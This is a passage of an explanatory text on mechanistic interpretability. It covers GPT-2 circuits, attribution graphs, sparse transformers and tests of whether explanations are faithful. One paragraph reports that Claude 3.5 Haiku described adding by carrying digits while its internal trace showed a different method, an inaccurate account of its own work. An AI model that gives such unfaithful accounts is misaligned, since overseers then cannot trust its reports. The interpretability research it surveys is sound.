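Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to break down, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to copy the name. The team suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had caused this by favouring models with spare heads. Backup heads are a problem for the whole procedure, because a head can matter a good deal and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it.

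The finished circuit has 26 heads. When the team set everything else in the attention layers to average values, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model, so a close match is limited evidence for the circuit. The team therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two would fail in the same way. They did when the team removed heads at random or one type at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the entire effect. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the team could not say what they had in common.

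The account also covers only attention. The model still did the task when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP after the first, but failed when they removed all of those MLPs together. The team did not work out what the MLPs contribute, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating *both* names should confuse it. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

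The size of the circuit depends partly on the criteria for including heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) paired each sentence with one that repeats the other name, and looked for the smallest set of heads that passes a threshold of 0.9 on its own measure. Three heads were enough, while the best single head scored only 0.073 and the best pair 0.466. With the threshold at 0.95, the smallest set found had four heads. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' figure of 26, which is larger partly because they wanted every head that takes part, including the spares.

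### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed a well-chosen task and many matched sentences, and their smallest unit was a whole attention head. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt (the text the model continues) and needs no prior guess about the mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

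The method first builds a *replacement model*, in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. These transcoders are "cross-layer", meaning that a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This keeps explanations short, because one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

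A replacement model only roughly copies the original model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or that were very easy to predict. The researchers therefore correct the copy for the prompt under study. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also *freeze the attention patterns*, so that every head attends exactly where it did in the original model, and freeze the factors that rescale the numbers in each layer. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but because the researchers built it to do so, the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

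With attention and rescaling frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is the earlier node's activation times a fixed weight:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature (an activation of 5 times a weight of 0.4), 1.5 from a feature for capital cities and 0.5 from an error node. The Texas feature supplies half of the total input of 4.0. If 60% of the Texas feature's own input comes from the word "Dallas", the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the answer gives an estimate of how much that node influences the answer.

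The full *attribution graph*, which shows every active feature and every contribution, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by removing the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand, mostly based on texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles.

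The graph describes the copy, so the researchers finally test it on the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features there and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. They fix the labels and groups before this test, which guards against relabelling them to fit the results. But the test is still fairly lenient, because the researchers usually try the change at several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

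### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and capital-city features together activate features that promote "Austin". But Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

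Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for capital cities, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capital cities led to answers that were not capitals. In the most direct test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain that result, so it is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. Some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that those features fit the circuit less well.

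### What the model does when it adds

The same method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The digit path depends on what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which responds to one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature that takes both numbers directly as input cannot stand for "the sum is 5". Such a feature is active when f(a) + g(b) is above zero, where f(a) and g(b) are the contributions of the two numbers. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) is above zero. Rearranging the terms shows that f(1) + g(3) or f(2)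 + g(4) must also be above zero, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The lookup features also work outside arithmetic exercises. One is active in an academic citation where the model must predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

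When the model was asked how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit paths as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does look up 6 plus 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by being trained to predict correct sums, and separately learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written.

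However, even the method found by tracing a circuit may depend on the tool used. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations point out, in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that Kantamneni and colleagues found a quite different method of addition in other language models. Those models seemed to arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the network that adds modulo 113. According to the review, transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate lookup features. These features may reproduce the right answer on each prompt without reflecting how the model represents numbers as a whole.

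### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is subjective, since it depends on their own sense of when they had learned something, but it is still useful because papers about circuits seldom mention how often the search failed.

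Ameisen and colleagues discuss several reasons. The most serious is frozen attention, which means that the graph takes as given where the model attends. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is what an explanation of an induction head needs to show. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model chose B because it attended to B, but not why it attended to B.

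Error nodes can also hide the important part of the computation. The model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Newer transcoders reduce this problem only somewhat. On 100 prompts, the best one in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) had a replacement score of 0.617, which means that about 62% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, while the rest started in error nodes.

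A third difficulty is that the graphs show only active features, while an explanation sometimes depends on an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model makes something up, a researcher may have to find out what suppressed these features. The team did this by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin, but with millions of inactive features, it is hard to know which ones to examine.

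Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model continues with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it takes a lot of work and makes prompts hard to compare. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the published diagrams greatly simplify it.

Finally, the copy may reach the same answer through different steps than the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

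### Tracing attention

Anthropic has since dealt with part of the attention problem. A head's attention score measures how well a query at one position matches a key at another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at each of the two positions as a sum of features, with activations a and b and directions f and g. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

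score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here W stands for the head's weights. Each term in the sum is how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention.

In the Aunt Sally text, the important heads respond to a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers had to remove this feature from the keys of 3–10% of all heads before the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes, so heads in this much larger model also seem to compensate for each other. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to a different option changed the model's choice.

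The method does not yet explain why a head attends less to some positions than to others. A full explanation would include this because positions compete for a head's attention, but so far the researchers can find it out only by inspecting the scores by hand. Other groups have also extended the graphs. According to Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts interpretability tools, the OpenMOSS team has built replacement models with readable components for attention as well as for MLPs, and has redrawn the Dallas graph for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to FLUX.1, which generates images. The model still produced broadly the same images when transcoders replaced all 32 of the MLPs studied, without error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how a Gemma model combines images and text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit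 from each graph.

### Training a network to have small circuits

All these methods try to untangle a network that has already been trained. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the source of the circuit that closes Python strings, are trained to be less tangled from the start. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each grid and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. They then wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible answers, and for each task pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could do it.

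The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models, and some were fairly well separated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the circuit that tracks nested brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

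A third circuit tracks whether a Python variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers could explain this circuit's main steps but not every node, and in their more complex tasks many nodes still had several roles.

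For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach ever to produce a leading model.

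The method would therefore be most useful if its results carried over to ordinary models. Ordinary models made the same bracket mistake on long lists, which is some evidence that the results do carry over. To test this more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

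These are two hand-picked features in a four-layer model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The bridges also existed because the team had trained the two models to match. The tests show that the sparse model can help locate information about the quotation mark in the ordinary model, but the ordinary model may still process that information through a much larger and messier circuit.

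### One behaviour on one family of inputs

A circuit explains how a network produces one behaviour on one family of inputs. An attribution graph covers only a single prompt. The joint review by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others compares it to the trace of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general method.

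A circuit also does not fully explain its own components. Wang and colleagues use "name mover" to describe what a head does in sentences about Mary and John. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and found that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One of these heads was already known to help the model track line length by attending from each line break to an earlier one. But it also connects the pieces of long words that are split into several tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". These three jobs look unrelated. For the head that picks out the right answer in multiple-choice questions, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. Its more general job seems to be finding whatever earlier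 content the model is about to repeat, although the researchers couldn't define this precisely enough to test it.

When Luger and colleagues tested the first head on every year from 1000 to 1999, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the examples had suggested a simple rule covering the whole range.

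## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

Many false explanations fail when someone tries more inputs, as Luger and colleagues did with their list of years. But an explanation of a mechanism also implies what would happen if part of the network were different, and running the unchanged network cannot test that. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it, and the main tests of an explanation are interventions.

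### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The most common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the network can still do the task. If it can, circuit researchers call the circuit faithful. This is weaker than faithfulness as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, because the test compares only outputs, not the steps in between.

Wang and colleagues wrote the test as a formula for their circuit in GPT-2 small, which picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. The circuit is faithful if

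|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For their circuit it is 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and that either can do the whole task alone, with a logit difference of 3.5. Then C₁ is perfectly faithful, although the model also uses C₂. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model. A circuit is complete if

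|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every choice of K within the circuit, where ∖ means "without". In the example, removing all of C₁ leaves the supposed circuit empty, so its logit difference falls to 0, while the model still reaches 3.5 through C₂.

Testing every choice of K is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. A circuit may therefore pass only because nobody tried the set that would have exposed a gap. Random sets missed the gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The search that exposed them also found similarly bad sets for the cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads, so the hardest version of the test gave no reason to prefer the more careful account.

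The full model passes both tests trivially, so a third criterion, minimality, rules out unnecessary parts. For each component v there must be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In a circuit that includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ has no effect while C₂ can take over, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. Every head in the name circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, and for some heads Wang and colleagues had to choose K with care. Researchers who can choose K freely have many chances to make a component look necessary.

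### One circuit, many scores

All three measures depend on F, which depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what one later component receives from it
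- what to put in its place
- whether to treat each position in the text separately
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing whole outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced single connections instead, the score rose substantially. When they also kept positions separate, which best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, the median was well over 100%. This means that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring positions lowered the score, as did using activations from another sentence instead of averages. The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the giver first.

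The score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But it recovers 75% on one sentence and 200% on the other, and those percentages average 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave a much higher score on the real circuit. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

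Some of these scores differ because they measure performance on different tasks. When activations outside the circuit are replaced with averages, the circuit only has to choose between the names, whereas with zeros it must also work out that a name should come next. Both methods are valid, but a score such as "87% faithful" is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

The choice of sentences matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on one circuit that an automated method found in GPT-2 using sentences about two people. The circuit scored only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

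### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components belong to a circuit, but not what they do. Relabelling every head in the name circuit at random would not change the score. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which also checks the labels.

The researcher first writes down what each component supposedly computes and which features of the input it depends on. Any two inputs that share those features should then produce interchangeable activations in that component. Suppose the researcher claims that a group of neurons in the network that adds modulo 113 depends only on the sum of the two input numbers. On the input 50 + 70, the researcher can replace these neurons' activations with the ones from 3 + 4, because both sums equal 7 modulo 113. If the neurons also carry information about the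 separate numbers, and later parts of the network use it, the swap will change the output. The researcher also replaces the activations of components that supposedly don't matter with activations from random inputs.

The test makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows at once, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

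Each L is a loss, and L_random is the loss when the output is unrelated to the input. If the model's loss is 1.0, the random loss is 3.0 and the loss after scrubbing is 1.4, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

A vague hypothesis can pass the test easily. If someone claims only that the whole network computes the whole answer, the test allows no swaps inside the network, so the score is perfect. Errors can also cancel out, because the score is an average and a swap that worsens performance on some inputs may improve it on others.

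Another problem is that researchers can seldom apply the test to every path through the network. The test treats each path separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 attention heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or roughly 95 quadrillion, paths through the 12 layers.

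### Causal abstraction

In causal scrubbing, researchers make changes that should have no effect if the explanation is true. Researchers using causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, instead make changes that should have one particular effect.

The researcher writes a program that may describe the network and assigns each of its variables to part of the network's activations. Take a network that receives four shapes and has to decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The program might compute L (whether the first two match) and R (whether the last two match), and then output whether L equals R. The test is an interchange intervention, in which L takes the value it would have on a different input:

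| | Shapes | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | circle, circle, square, star | true | false | false |
| Source input | circle, square, star, star | false | true | false |
| Base input with L from the source | | false | false | **true** |

The researcher makes the same swap in the network, by copying the activations assigned to L from the source run into the base run. If the network now outputs "true", it agrees with the program. Both original inputs give "false", so the network cannot get this right by simply repeating the source's answer. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

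IIA = swaps on which the network and the program agree / all swaps tested

A variable such as L may correspond to a direction across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations that makes the network agree with the program as often as possible. This makes the test more powerful, but it also gives a false explanation more ways to pass.

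### A pathway the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction can mislead. Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The unit h₁ also carries the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ would affect the output if it were not always 0.

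We now run the network on 1 and patch in the activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the two runs differ in h₁ and the direction ties h₁ to h₂, so the patch pushes h₂ to a value it never has in an ordinary run. The network can seem to store its input along this direction, even though h₃, the only unit that normally passes the input on, still has the value 1.

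Large networks have many dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of an MLP's activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first. They searched the residual stream and the MLP just before it, which earlier work found contributes almost nothing to the task. To detect the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that does not affect later components and patched again. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. Above 100%, the wrong name on average has the higher logit, as intended.

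| Location | Patch everything | Patch the learned direction | Patch it without the unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Removing the unread part only slightly weakens the direction in the residual stream, but it eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP. Patching the whole MLP also has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is genuine. They also show that a patch of this kind is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, which may explain why other researchers could change a "fact" in a model by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

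Geiger's group rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to h₃ in the small example, which everyone agrees carries the signal. With its unread part removed, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right answer. The MLP patch also changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. They distrusted the percentages in the table because a patch can halve a logit difference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. They also objected that in a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting.

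The objection about h₃ is correct but less serious than it seems. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the units in their small network are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and the check did separate two very different cases there. The objection about small probabilities also matters less for GPT-2, which is usually confident on this task. Cutting an average logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% lowers the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main finding, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two teams agree on most of the facts. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but claiming that the network normally uses that direction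 requires further evidence.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a rotation, which is a linear operation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might store a variable in some more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

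- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer can produce every possible output, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the theorem holds because activations that differ for every input identify the input. A flexible enough function can use them to look up the input and rearrange them so that every swap gives the predicted result. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

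Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions in practice, aligning Pythia language models of four sizes with a simple algorithm for the task with two names. One variable in the algorithm records the order of the names. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training, but the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were random. For the largest model, an eight-layer alignment function gave almost perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

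These alignments failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so researchers can guard against them by testing with new names. Wu and colleagues had also insisted on separate test examples, but that may not be enough, because the functions did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

Another defence is to allow only linear alignments, whose scores followed the large model's ability much more closely. Their scores were still sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks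 do. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for now, but a researcher who uses only linear alignments would be unlikely to discover an exception.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a tiny network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

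The team first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

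As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, presumably because less of the network was unused.

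The circuit counts somewhat overstate the problem, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two, and a part that works on its own need not be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. The alignments are harder to dismiss, since Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal ones and tested them with interventions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can make such a count for a language model, so it is unknown whether large models have the problem to the same degree. GPT-2's backup heads show that these models have at least some of the redundancy that causes it.

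### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues point out that physics has similar cases. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network both predict its behaviour and help people control it, we might not need to choose between them either.

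This argument works only if the explanations agree about every case that matters. In the example with two redundant circuits, one researcher may find C₁ and another C₂. Both explanations predict ordinary outputs perfectly. But if the behaviour is harmful and someone removes C₁ to stop it, the first researcher will wrongly expect this to work.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the point precisely by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as "What would the output be if this neuron were zero?" The error of an explanation e is

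error(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e implies)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and D. These choices single out one explanation only if exactly one has the lowest error. When some explanation fits perfectly, dropping questions can never reduce the number that fit, whereas adding questions can. If several circuits pass an ablation test, interchange interventions may therefore distinguish between them, though in the XOR network many alignments passed those as well.

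The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain, or at least saying that there are several, instead of presenting one as *the* mechanism. It accepts that a network may run one true algorithm, but argues that identifying it requires evidence that rules out the others.

### Systems with known mechanisms

Researchers can check their methods on a system that people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used standard neuroscience methods to analyse a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were essential to one game but not to the others. Each of these transistors performs some simple general operation that the game happens to need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor"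 would misdescribe its function. Ablating an attention head on a single task carries the same risk of correctly identifying a necessary part but misjudging what it does.

For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is Tracr, a tool that compiles a readable program into the weights of a small transformer. Even for a Tracr network, the right answer can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues examined one that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries each character's position in the text to an attention head. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same for every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. But it seems essential when its activations are set to zero, which erases the positions.

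An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits scored them against a reference circuit defined by setting activations to zero, although the methods used activations from other texts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that was also defined with activations from other texts, and applied every method to individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

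Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so success on Tracr may not carry over to ordinary models. InterpBench, a collection of test networks published in 2024, was designed to narrow this gap. Each network was trained so that interchange interventions have the same effects as in a chosen program, and so that the parts outside the intended circuit do not affect the output. One of the networks contains a circuit for the task with two names. These weights are more realistic than compiled ones, but a network trained to contain one clean mechanism may still be easier to explain than one trained only to predict text.

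The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares methods on four tasks and five models. The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate each connection's effect from gradients or learn which components to switch off. DAS did best at finding a program's variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it learns from labelled examples of the swaps the benchmark uses. Sutter and colleagues' results are another reason not to treat a high score as proof that the network uses the variable.

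Researchers can also test a method on a system that lacks any relevant mechanism. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found active regions because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. A probe used the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. Random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

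The remedy is to compare every result with the same analysis of a randomised network. If a trained network beats 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Other controls, such as randomising a single layer or shuffling the labels, need less compute, and none requires retraining the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar. It catches methods that would find something in any network, but both of the researchers with redundant circuits would pass it.

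### Simplicity, unification and scope

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the one that is simpler, connects more facts or covers more cases. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such virtues from several schools of philosophy and propose using them to judge explanations of networks. One virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, meaning that a good explanation should stop fitting the evidence if its details are changed. The XOR network's explanations are easy to vary, since one can often reinterpret a neuron as a different logical step and still fit the evidence.

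Simplicity is the most popular virtue and the hardest to apply. It could mean having the fewest components, the shortest description or the fewest kinds of parts, and these can favour different explanations. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different mechanism just because it has one more node. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Simplicity also cannot decide between two explanations that are mirror images of each other, like C₁ and C₂.

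Simplicity also conflicts with accuracy. The one-sentence account of the name circuit leaves out the heads that lower the score of the right answer and the backup heads that take over when others are disabled. Including them makes the account more complete but harder to remember. Compact proofs are one of the few methods that measure simplicity and accuracy together.

Unification and scope have similar drawbacks. An account that covers many networks has to leave out whatever differs between them, and someone may need those differences to predict a particular network's mistakes. An account with a wide scope has to hold on more kinds of input, so a narrower one is easier to make faithful but less useful. Wang and colleagues' circuit scores well on 15 sentence templates, but its score would probably drop if the test included every English sentence about people giving things to each other.

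None of these virtues is evidence that an explanation is true. Training rewards low error, so there is no general reason to expect a network to learn mechanisms that people find elegant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a way to narrow the candidate explanations, provided that researchers report it as an assumption and not as a finding about the network.

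## Can an AI write the explanation, and should it be believed?

The OpenAI team that explained how a small model closes Python strings spent about a day on that circuit. The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. At one neuron a day, a person would need more than 800 years to explain them all. Researchers have therefore tried to get language models to write the explanations. This takes much less human time, but someone still has to check whether the explanations are true.

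### Labels for neurons

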